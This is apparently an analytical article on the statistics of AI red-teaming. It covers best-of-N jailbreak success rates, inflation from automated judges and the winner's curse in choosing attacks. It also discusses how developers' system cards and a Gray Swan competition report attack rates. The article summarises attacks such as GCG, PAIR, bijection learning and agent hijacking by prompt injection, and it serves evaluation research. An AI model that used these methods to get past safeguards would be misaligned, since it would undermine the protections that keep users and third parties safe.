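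More attempts can also reverse the ranking of target models. When Beyer and colleagues attacked two models with GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B after one attempt, which succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma and 37% for Llama. With 50 attempts, the attack succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. A buyer choosing the safer of these two models would need to know how many attempts to expect from an attacker.

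How far to trust the extrapolation depends on whether a Beta distribution fits the data. It passed the statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations and fit worst where unusually many requests broke almost always or almost never. A plain Beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never break, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that even this extension failed on its data, where some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. The fitted curve missed a rate the researchers had already measured, and they drew no conclusion beyond 100 attempts. Before relying on the model's forecasts, other teams should make the same check by hiding some of their larger-N measurements and seeing whether the model predicts them.

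### How repeated attempts multiply a judge's mistakes

Now suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. With one attempt per request, the measured ASR is 1%, a tolerable error. With 100 independent attempts per request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%, so the reported ASR would be about 63% even though every response was harmless.

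For a model that sometimes does comply, Chouldechova and colleagues give the probability q that the judge reports a success on one attempt:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If attempts and errors are independent, the measured rate on a request after N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the measured rate on one attempt. For example, if a request has a true success rate of 0.1% per attempt and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the measured rate on one attempt is 1.1%, which is one percentage point too high. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one reported success is 67%, while the chance of at least one real success is 9.5%.

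Missed successes distort the best-of-N rate much less than false positives do, because the judge can still catch a later success on the same request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the judge's only fault is to miss one success in ten, the best-of-100 rate falls from 63% to 60%. A judge can therefore be suitable for one-attempt tests, where the two kinds of error may roughly cancel, but far too lenient for best-of-N tests.

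The 63% figure depends on the false positives being spread evenly over the requests. In practice they probably cluster on requests that provoke ambiguous answers, so fewer requests are affected, for the same reason that unequal difficulty lowers the best-of-N rate. Nguyen and colleagues also present the error rate in their similar example, which uses 50 attempts, as hypothetical.

Their experiment gives an idea of how large the problem is. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a common program for running models locally. Three automatic judges assessed the responses.

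| Judge | One attempt | Any of 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stock refusal phrase in the response | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model scoring specificity and convincingness | 0% | 50% |

Keyword matching found at least one response without a listed refusal phrase for every request, but some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The researchers also looked through the responses and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. This informal estimate rested on one author's subjective judgement, though it agreed well with the strictest judge on the requests that judge had counted as broken.

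If the 42% is about right, then extra attempts account for 42 points of the rise from 0% to 100% under keyword matching, and the judge's errors account for the other 58. The 42 points reflect a real weakness that the one-attempt test did not show. If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.54% per attempt would produce the 42%. At that rate, a test with one attempt on each of 50 requests would find no breaks about three-quarters of the time.

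Larger human checks give similar results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from several attacks on four open-weight models. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, even though their instructions counted a response as harmful if it tried to help but was factually wrong. (The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, but its counts show that 22% is the harmful share.) In one comparison, a best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest measured ASR. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, the same attack had the lowest ASR.

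Multiplying by precision can overcorrect. It suits a test that stops at the first flagged response, because the probability that this response is real equals the precision. If the team keeps going and collects ten flagged responses for a request, and each has an independent 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 92%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. People should then read them, because the judge could have made the same mistake on all ten.

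Beyer and colleagues compared part of their data with human labels and found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than the single-response baseline, so best-of-N rates are not always the more inflated ones. The effect of false positives depends on the judge, the target model and the number of attempts. A team should therefore validate its judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the highest-scoring response.

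### When many attempts are the right test

Real attackers do try again after a refusal. If an attacker can make 100 attempts, the best-of-100 rate is the right number and the one-attempt rate understates the danger. Beyer and colleagues correctly argue that the risk in deployment comes from many users generating many responses, which a single response per request cannot capture. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the stronger of two attacks on a defended Llama model succeeded on 4.7% of requests with one attempt and 67% within 100 attempts, so a developer who saw only the first figure might consider the defence a success.

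The right number of attempts, N, depends on the attacker. Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can make thousands of attempts, while a user of a hosted service may lose the account first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives frequent account suspensions as one reason for leaving proprietary models out of its tests. The best-of-N rate also assumes that attackers can always recognise the useful answer among N responses. This is easy for an insulting letter but much harder for technical instructions that they don't understand.

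The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker wants one particular thing. In the right-hand column of the first table, one request in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none, so 100 attempts on a single randomly chosen request succeed only 10% of the time. An attacker who spreads 100 attempts over 100 randomly chosen requests, and would accept any success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Using the average p is correct for this second attacker. Feng and colleagues give a separate formula for each case.

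A team has to state its N and use the same N for every attack or system it compares, including the unmodified requests. When Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, another 2023 model, the ranking reversed when both attacks had the same response limit. An attack that rewrites the request led one based on nested fiction by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses and the fiction attack had one. With at most five each, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the response limit doesn't explain the whole reversal. A curve of ASR against N would have shown more than either pair of numbers. The curve also guards against choosing an N so large that every attack scores near 100% and the differences disappear.

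Making more attempts per request does not make up for testing few requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured 50% under the strictest judge using 5,000 responses but only 50 requests, so the standard error is still about 7 points. A team that measures several strategies this way and reports the highest best-of-N rate is therefore still subject to the winner's curse.

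## How large the bias is in measured data

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of the bias, using ordinary prompts. Developers often write many versions of an instruction for a model, try each on a small set of questions, and keep the version that scores best. The study measured how far the winner's score exceeds its accuracy on new questions, using three text-classification tasks and two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It tested no attacks, but picking the best of many prompts by their scores is the same step as picking the best of many attack strategies.

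The researchers built four correctness matrices, tables that record whether each prompt led to the right answer on each question. They could then repeatedly draw a random set of prompts and questions from a table and pick the best-scoring prompt without running the model again. They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of questions from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly with the square root of the number of questions, as the theory predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, it reached 8.8 percentage points on a task called Subj.

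The prompts were also highly correlated. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model added the least variety. Their effective number was about 2–4% of the actual number, compared with 14–24% for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases. A red team that asks a model for a hundred variants of an attack may also get the equivalent of only a few independent ones.

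### Does correlation raise or lower the bias?

The preprint's results suggest that correlated pools have less selection bias than independent candidates, because their effective number of candidates is low. The preprint nevertheless presents correlation as a reason for more bias. It also finds that a correction based on the full number of prompts is far too large. Part of the excess comes from the formula if the correction uses the bound √(2 ln m), which gives 3.03 standard errors for 100 candidates instead of the correct 2.51.

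But the estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 effective independent candidates looks too low. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so a bias of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. Producing a bias that large requires about 16 independent candidates, whereas 3.5 candidates would produce a bias of less than 5 points.

The likely explanation is that "effective number" has two meanings. One of the preprint's two estimators is a participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions the variation between scores has. If every pair among K prompts has the same correlation r, it equals

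K / (1 + (K − 1) r²)

The participation ratio for 105 prompts with a correlation of 0.5 is 3.9. The selection bias for 100 such prompts, at an accuracy of 50%, is √0.5 × 5 × 2.51 = 8.9 points, which is the bias expected from about 16 independent prompts. The participation ratio is much lower because it counts the variation shared by all prompts, which doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. This doesn't explain why the preprint's other estimator, which works from the observed selection gap, also gives a low number.

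Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model on the same 64 benchmark questions. Their results can be used to separate the effect of correlation from the effect of real differences in accuracy. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the bias that eight equally accurate configurations with independent errors would have, calculated from the study's variances. The second also assumes equal accuracy but uses the actual correlation. The third shows the winner's actual selective bias, which also reflects the real differences in accuracy.

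| Benchmark | Equal and independent | Equal and correlated | Actual bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 8.5 points | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
| GSM8K | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The actual bias is between a quarter and just over two-fifths of the simple formula's figure. On MMLU-Pro, correlation alone makes eight configurations equivalent to about three independent ones. The configurations were variations on a single model, so attack strategies that work in very different ways could be less correlated.

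The study also includes a pool of classifiers that differ only in their random seed. For eight of them tested on 64 shared items, the selection bias was 1.1 points, as large as the whole range of their true accuracies.

### Searches that keep reusing the same test

Many red teams develop their strategies as they test. They modify the best attack so far, test the new version on the same requests, and keep it if it scores higher. Hu and Tang studied a similar loop, in which language models rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers then measured accuracy on 600 questions that weren't used in the selection.

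In loops that selected on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang preregistered this comparison, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings.

They also checked their formula for the bias against instructions that the loops accepted in the first generation, before any questions were reused. With 16 questions, the formula predicted that the measured gain would be 9.0 points too high, and it was 9.1 points too high. With 64 questions, the predicted bias was 3.8 points and the observed bias was 3.2. These figures are averages, and in some settings the prediction was off by several points. Between generations 11 and 20, the bias with 16 questions averaged 13.6 points, so a formula for one round of selection does not cover a long search on the same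 test.

The error can be many times larger than the real improvement. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a published method for improving prompts, from an already good starting point. With 16 validation questions, the selected prompts appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* uses held-out data to correct the error in the same kind of search.

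Safety tests usually use more than 16 requests, though often not many more. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, and note that few papers report such intervals. If a team tested 20 independent strategies, each with a true success rate of 50%, the highest measured rate would be about 15 points too high with 40 requests and 7 points too high with 159.

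### The best configuration and the typical one

Maple and colleagues published the success rate of every configuration they tried, so their data show how much of an attack's lead could be luck. Besides the nine configurations of PAIR, they tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Every configuration faced the same 100 requests. To describe how far the best result is from the typical one, they define the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

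VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of zero means that all configurations did equally well, and a value close to 1 means that the best one did far better than the average. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many points of the best rate are due to luck. It is not from the paper, and the following paragraphs explain it.

| Attack and target | Best | Mean | Union | VSM | Luck in the best rate |
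| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 | 3 points |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 | 3 points |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 | 2 points |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 | 5–7 points |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 | 1 point |

The gap between the best and the mean success rate includes real differences between strategies as well as the winner's curse. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the gap is 65 points, and nearly all of it is real. The 36 measured rates have a variance of about 598 squared points, and testing on 100 requests accounts for only about 8 of these. By the paper's definition of the settings, the six strongest configurations left all 26 letters unchanged, so they used no code. They averaged 66%, while the thirty that did use a code averaged 6%.

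Luck matters only among configurations with a realistic chance of winning. Two of the six had nearly the same result, 81% and 80%, each with a standard error of about 4 points. If their true rates are equal and their errors independent, the higher measured rate will be too high by 0.56 × 4 ≈ 2.2 points on average. A second estimate splits the winner's 15-point lead over the average of the six into real differences and noise, as in case B. Noise accounts for about 11% of the variance among the six, and 11% of 15 points is 1.7 points. Even if all six had the same true rate, the expected bias would be only 6 points. The table uses the second method for every row, comparing the winner with its close rivals (the six configurations without a code, or the three PAIR templates at three rounds).

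The results are too close to tell which of the two configurations is better. On data modelled on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* finds that when the test questions are redrawn, the reported winner is truly the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task.

Luck plays a larger part in the bijection learning results on Qwen3-0.6B. The best configuration broke 52% of requests, and the other five broke between 33% and 39%. Noise alone would account for more than half of the variance among the six. If the same share of the winner's lead is noise, the 52% is about 7 points too high, assuming independent errors. Together the six broke 83% of requests, below the 95% expected from independent results, so their results are probably correlated. Allowing for that reduces the estimated excess to about 5 points, so the winner's true rate is more likely to be around 46% than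 52%.

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, most of the 29-point gap comes from the number of rounds. The three templates averaged 20% after one round and 59% after three, because extra rounds give the attack more attempts. The last 10 points, from 59% to 69%, come from choosing the best template. Perhaps 3 of those 10 points are luck, though three templates are too few for a precise estimate.

The VSM combines all these causes and also depends on which configurations a team includes. Without the thirty weak configurations, the VSM for bijection learning on Mistral-7B would fall from 0.80 to 0.19, even though the best attack would be the same. In case A, where all 20 strategies are equally good, the VSM would be about 0.22 from noise alone. Maple and colleagues propose the measure as a check on whether a headline rate is typical of an attack. It works as that check for a stated list of configurations,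 but it does not measure how much the headline rate would fall on new requests.

The PAIR templates seem much less correlated with each other than the prompts in the classification study. With one round, the templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests on Mistral-7B. If these results were independent, at least one template would break 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49% of the requests, and the measured union was 48%. After three rounds, the union was 88%, compared with 93% under independence. A sample of 100 requests is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but a red team that used the low effective numbers from the classification study would probably correct its results by too little.

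### What happened when researchers ran attacks again

A direct test of the winner's curse would rerun the highest-scoring of several strategies on new requests under the same conditions and report both success rates. No published red-team evaluation appears to have done exactly this, but some studies come close.

*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (2024) reports an attack's success rates on the 20 requests used to develop it and on 50 unseen ones. The rate was lower on the unseen requests for all five models tested, by an average of 12 points. It fell from 90% to 68% on GPT-4 Turbo, from 55% to 44% on GPT-4o mini, and from 96% to 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These drops measure more than selection bias, because the search had also adapted the attack to the 20 requests. The samples are also small, and the 22-point drop on GPT-4 Turbo has a standard error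 of about 9 points. The 96% rate could come from exactly 20 requests only if it is an average over several runs.

In *Don't Say No* (2024), by contrast, attacks developed on one set of requests had similar success rates on other sets. The comparison used a sample of the optimised attacks, and there is no sign that the researchers chose them for their high scores. There is no reason to expect attacks chosen without regard to score to do worse on a second test, so this result is compatible with a winner's curse among the top scorers.

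The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the 81% success rate in its agent-hijacking tests on held-out tasks, which is the right kind of test. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks also worked in three environments not used to develop them. But CAISI gives no success rate for the development tasks, so readers can't calculate how much the rate fell on the held-out ones. The 81% may also be slightly too high, because it is the rate for the new attack that did best on those same held-out tasks.

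Repeating an attack on the same requests reveals much less about selection. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them with the original papers' settings as far as possible. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with differences ranging from −16 to +20 points. This small average difference does not show that published rates are free of the winner's curse, for two reasons.

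First, the new runs used the same public sets of requests. An attack that owed its high rate to requests that happened to suit it would have the same advantage again, so only the luck in the model's individual responses could disappear. Second, the team tried again to rebuild an attack only when its rate was more than 10 points below the published one, and kept the new version only if it did at least as well. This happened for six attacks. Without the extra attempts, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates.

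Differences in implementation can easily hide a bias of this size. For five of the attacks, access to the original code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. Beyer and Xhonneux's team found that GCG's success rate on one Llama model ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable software settings. A lower rate in a replication is therefore weak evidence of a winner's curse, unless the replication uses the same code and settings.

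*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that replays of previously successful attack sequences succeeded 10.8% of the time on Opus, 19.4% on GPT-5.4 and 60.8% on Gemini. Without the sequences discovered against the same target, the rates were 2.7%, 7.3% and 40.3%. The first set of rates includes replays on both the original target and other models, so a replay may have failed because the first success was lucky or because the attack doesn't transfer. Either way, a sequence that has succeeded once can have a low success rate when replayed.

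CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports follow-up tests of transfer. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. The article gives no before-and-after success rates, so it is evidence that the models share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much luck had raised the winning attacks' rates.

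### Expected bias for different test designs

Without direct re-tests, a reader can estimate the bias from the design of the evaluation. The important quantities are the number of strategies m, the standard error SE, and the true spread s, which is the standard deviation of the strategies' true rates. Hu and Tang's formula then becomes

bias ≈ κ(m) × SE² / √(SE² + s²)

The table gives the result in percentage points for strategies with an average true rate of 30%, one attempt per request, and independent errors.

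| Strategies | Requests per strategy | No true spread | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.2 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
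| 100 | 100 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The formula assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution, so its results can be off by up to about a point.

Adding requests reduces the bias more when the strategies differ in their true effectiveness. With a spread of 10 points, going from 100 to 400 requests cuts the bias to little more than a quarter of its original size, compared with half when the strategies are equally effective. The reduction is greater because the larger test also makes a mediocre strategy less likely to score highest.

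Testing strategies on the same requests correlates their errors, which lowers the figures in the table. If the correlation is r, (1 − r) × SE² replaces SE² in both places in the formula. For 20 strategies on 100 requests with a spread of 10 points, a correlation of 0.43 lowers the bias from 3.4 to 2.0 points. This is a larger proportional reduction than for equally good strategies.

If a team publishes all its measured rates, readers can estimate the spread of the true rates by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured rates and taking the square root. For the three PAIR templates on Mistral-7B after three rounds, the variance is 76 and the average squared standard error is about 24, which leaves a spread of about 7 points.

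The formula works badly when a few strategies are much stronger than the many others. The 36 bijection configurations on Mistral-7B have a true spread of about 24 points, so applying the formula to all of them would put the bias at only 0.7 points, less than half the estimate from the six that could plausibly have won. In such a case, it is better to apply the formula only to the plausible winners.

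## How published reports choose which attacks to show

To estimate the bias in a published rate, a reader needs to know how many strategies the team tried, how many requests it tested each one on, and how it chose which result to report. Published reports rarely give all three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and tests.

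The table below covers five tests. One comes from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and three come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The fifth is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use this benchmark.

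| Test | Attacks | Requests and attempts | Basis for choosing the attacks | Fresh data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, prompt injection | 1,804; number of submissions not disclosed | 37 scenarios | Success on many competition models | New target, old attacks |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Prompts from several attacker models | One fixed set covering three kinds of risk | Built to break older GPT models | New target; half the prompts from an attacker not used in training |
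| OpenAI, adaptive jailbreaks | Attackers that adjust over several turns | A result for each number of attempts | Taken from internal red-teaming exercises | New attacks on each target |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | 1,810; number of submissions not disclosed | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | Curated from two 2026 competitions | New target, old attacks |
| Gray Swan competition | Number of strategies not disclosed | 44 behaviours, 22 models, 1.8 million chats | None; every chat counts | No re-run reported |

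These tests mostly report a rate over a whole set of attacks rather than the rate of the single best one, so the simplest form of the winner's curse does not apply to them. Selection happens earlier, when someone decides which attacks to include in the set.

The developers report margins of error inconsistently. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreaks but none alongside its main prompt-injection figures. Anthropic gives margins for most of its tests on single harmful requests but not for its tests of malicious agent use. In one of the agent tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests in 90.3% of 610 runs, ten for each of 61 requests. The standard error would be 1.2 points if all the runs were independent, but 3.8 points if the model always did the same thing on all ten runs of a request. Readers can't tell which is closer without knowing how much the runs on each request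 varied.

Kaur found a similar gap in the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

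### Attacks built against other models

Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that competitors had submitted, removing duplicates and keeping those that worked on many of the target models. These attacks have inflated success rates on those models, partly because some succeeded there by luck and partly because competitors had tailored them to those models. Anthropic says in its card that this tailoring usually makes the targeted models do worse on the benchmark, so it reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target. This meant dropping some older models, but it allowed Anthropic to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

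This correction is sound because Fable 5.1's responses played no part in choosing the attacks, so luck on that model cannot have inflated the result. But the result measures how well attacks made for other systems carry over to Fable 5.1. A competition aimed at Fable 5.1 would probably find more effective attacks, so the benchmark likely understates what a determined attacker could do.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set has the problem that Anthropic tried to avoid. OpenAI instructed attacker models to break earlier GPT models, then used the resulting prompts to compare the new model with those earlier ones. Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts, and 100 work on an older system and 100 on a newer one, with only 10 in common. If a team keeps only the 100 prompts that worked on the older system, it will measure a success rate of 100% on that system and 10% on the newer one, even though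 the two are equally robust.

Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is smaller in practice. OpenAI also acknowledges that the older models' low scores are to be expected. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. This guards against the new model having learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair if that attacker also practised on them.

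In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built these evaluations the same way as the fixed set, the true improvement is probably smaller than 32.5 points. The adaptive test is fairer because its attackers adjust to each model. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, so it does seem to have improved.

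The two developers' results on the Gray Swan benchmark are also hard to compare because the sets of attacks differ slightly and the safeguards also differ. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without their special defences against prompt injection but with the company's standard blocking classifiers, which can redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

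### Picking the worst attacks for each request

A team can also select attacks separately for each request. On its evaluations hub, OpenAI describes goodness@0.1, which measures the model's safety against the most successful 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The aim is reasonable, since attackers will use whatever works best on their request, but this method can produce a much larger selection bias than picking the single most successful attack for the whole test.

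Suppose a team tries 30 techniques on every request and collects one response for each. Every technique has an independent 10% chance of working on any request, so none is better than any other. On a typical request, about three will succeed by luck. If the team picks the top 10% for each request, which is three techniques, their measured success rate will average 79%. Rerun on the same request, those three would succeed 10% of the time.

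Testing more requests does not help, because the team makes a new selection for each one. The team would have to collect more responses per technique, or use one set of responses to choose the techniques and another to measure them. The 79% would be right only for a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt, because luck would then play no part in which techniques succeed.

### What the competition's percentages mean

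In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and about 62,000 succeeded. The company divided each model's successes by its number of chats, which gave rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now old, but the way the competition produced its percentages is still relevant.

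Participants broke every model on all 44 behaviours, even though only 1.47% of chats with the most robust model produced a break. The rate describes how much effort a break took, which was about 68 chats for that model and about 15 for the least robust. The chats include early experiments and beginners' attempts, so the rate is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do.

The top five participants on the leaderboard each had exactly 924 unique breaks, which is 21 times 44. Such a tie is unlikely unless they had all reached a ceiling, so each had probably broken all 44 behaviours on 21 models. Their success rate per behaviour would then have been 100% on nearly every model.

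The ranking of the models is less certain than the large numbers suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a rate of 1.61%. If all chats were independent, the gap between it and the leader would be 2.9 standard errors. But one participant's chats tend to succeed or fail together, because they reuse the same ideas. Kaur gives the standard correction, the design effect, by which clustering multiplies the variance:

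design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

where c is the average number of tests in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the gap shrinks to about 1.6 standard errors. Active participants made far more than 25 chats, so the true correction could be larger.

The judging may also have been biased toward counting attacks as successes. The UK AI Security Institute helped calibrate the automated judge and reviewed participants' appeals by hand. Participants had reason to appeal rejected breaks but not wrongly accepted ones, so appeals would mostly have corrected missed successes.

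### Searches that end too early

A report can also make a system look too safe, most simply by stopping the search for attacks early. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A report that stopped after one attempt would have described the model as resisting about 95% of attacks.

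More recent results on the Gray Swan benchmark stop at 15 attempts, where Astra's rate was 8.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27.0%. Anthropic's version of the benchmark has about 49 attacks per scenario on average, so someone with the whole collection could try about three times as many attacks as a 15-attempt test.

Changing the kind of attack can raise the success rate even more than repeating an attack. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, measured a jailbreak success rate of 4.3% for GPT-5.2 in its baseline test and 78.5% when the attacks continued over several turns. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, new attacks raised the rate from 11% to 81%. A statistical correction of the lower figure could not have revealed the higher one in either case.

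Even the wording of the red team's instructions affects how much it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and method fixed. They made 45 versions from five real sets of instructions and used each version to generate 100 attacks on each of five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones.

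The researchers first sent the generated prompts directly to the target models, without success. They got useful results only after adding PAIR, the rewriting attack described earlier. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the models resisted everything. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that some reports don't describe the red team's instructions. Readers of those reports can't tell whether a low success rate means the model was robust or the red team was badly briefed.

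Tests that use only known attacks have a related weakness. In July 2026 Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new safety classifier after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. This is useful evidence that the repair works, but it concerns one attack that Anthropic already knew about when it built the classifier, and the next attack may have little in common with that one.

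### Too high and too low at the same time

The success rate reported for the strongest attack can be higher than that attack's true rate and still lower than the worst case. Suppose strategies have true success rates with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a red team tries five of them on 100 requests each, with independent errors. The highest measured rate will average about 43%, but that strategy's true rate will average just under 41%, so the reported rate will be about 2 points too high.

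If attackers outside the company try 1,000 strategies of the same general quality, and the true rates follow a normal distribution, the best strategy will have a true rate of about 62%. The headline rate therefore understates what those attackers could achieve by nearly 20 percentage points. Correcting it for the winner's curse would lower it to 41%, making it a better estimate for the named attack but a slightly worse guide to what the outside attackers could achieve.

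Testing more requests reduces the inflation but not the shortfall, which comes from strategies nobody on the team tried. The example understates the shortfall because it assumes that outsiders have no better ideas than the red team.

### What a clean result proves

Some tests find no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a 0% attack success rate for browser agents across 129 scenarios. How much such a result proves depends on how rare the harm of concern is.

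Kaur treats the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an unacceptable harm rate p₁. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate p₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of p₁. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ for a harm rate p, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

[ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]ⁿ

A value near zero is strong evidence of safety, and a value of 1 is no evidence. Kaur works through an example with 520 tests, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set.

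| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance that a system with this rate passes 520 tests cleanly | Factor by which a clean result cuts the odds | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

If harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are considered equally likely at the start, 520 tests with no harmful answers lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 7%. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result lowers it to just over 49%. A harm rate of 0.01% may still matter a great deal, because it would mean about 100 harmful answers in every million such requests.

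If 520 independent tests produce no breaks, we can be 95% confident that the true break rate is below 0.57%. For the 129 browser scenarios, the limit is 2.3%. A system with a true break rate of 1% would pass 129 independent tests without a break 27% of the time, so the clean browser result is good news about Opus 5 but doesn't show that the problem is solved.

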